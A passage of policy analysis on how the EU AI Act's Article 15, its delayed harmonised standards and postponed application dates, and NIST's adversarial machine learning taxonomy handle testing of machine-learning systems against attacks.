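Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state its accuracy under attack. A buyer may therefore learn only the system's average accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The Act's wording also differs from researchers' usage. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and natural changes in the data. The Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and adversarial examples in another, under cybersecurity. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", so it is unclear whether anyone has to develop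 a benchmark for attacks. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will fill some of the gaps.

The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so in practice the standards may determine which attacks companies test against.

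The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements now apply from these dates:

| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and remote face recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
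| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the rules applied |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A classifier sold in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 15.

The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, also leaves out several with obvious attackers. It includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. It includes remote biometric identification, which searches for a face in a database, but not checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Spam filters face no or minimal rules, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act ranks uses by the harm they could do to people's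 health, safety and rights, which is a reasonable aim for a law, but a bank can't infer from this exemption that nobody will attack its fraud detector.

The United States has a common vocabulary for attacks rather than a duty to test for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published it in March 2025 to inform later standards and practice guides. It does not require anyone to run a test, so it has no date of application. Companies can still use its terms to describe the attacker they assumed, provided they spell out the details, since many researchers define terms such as "black-box" differently.
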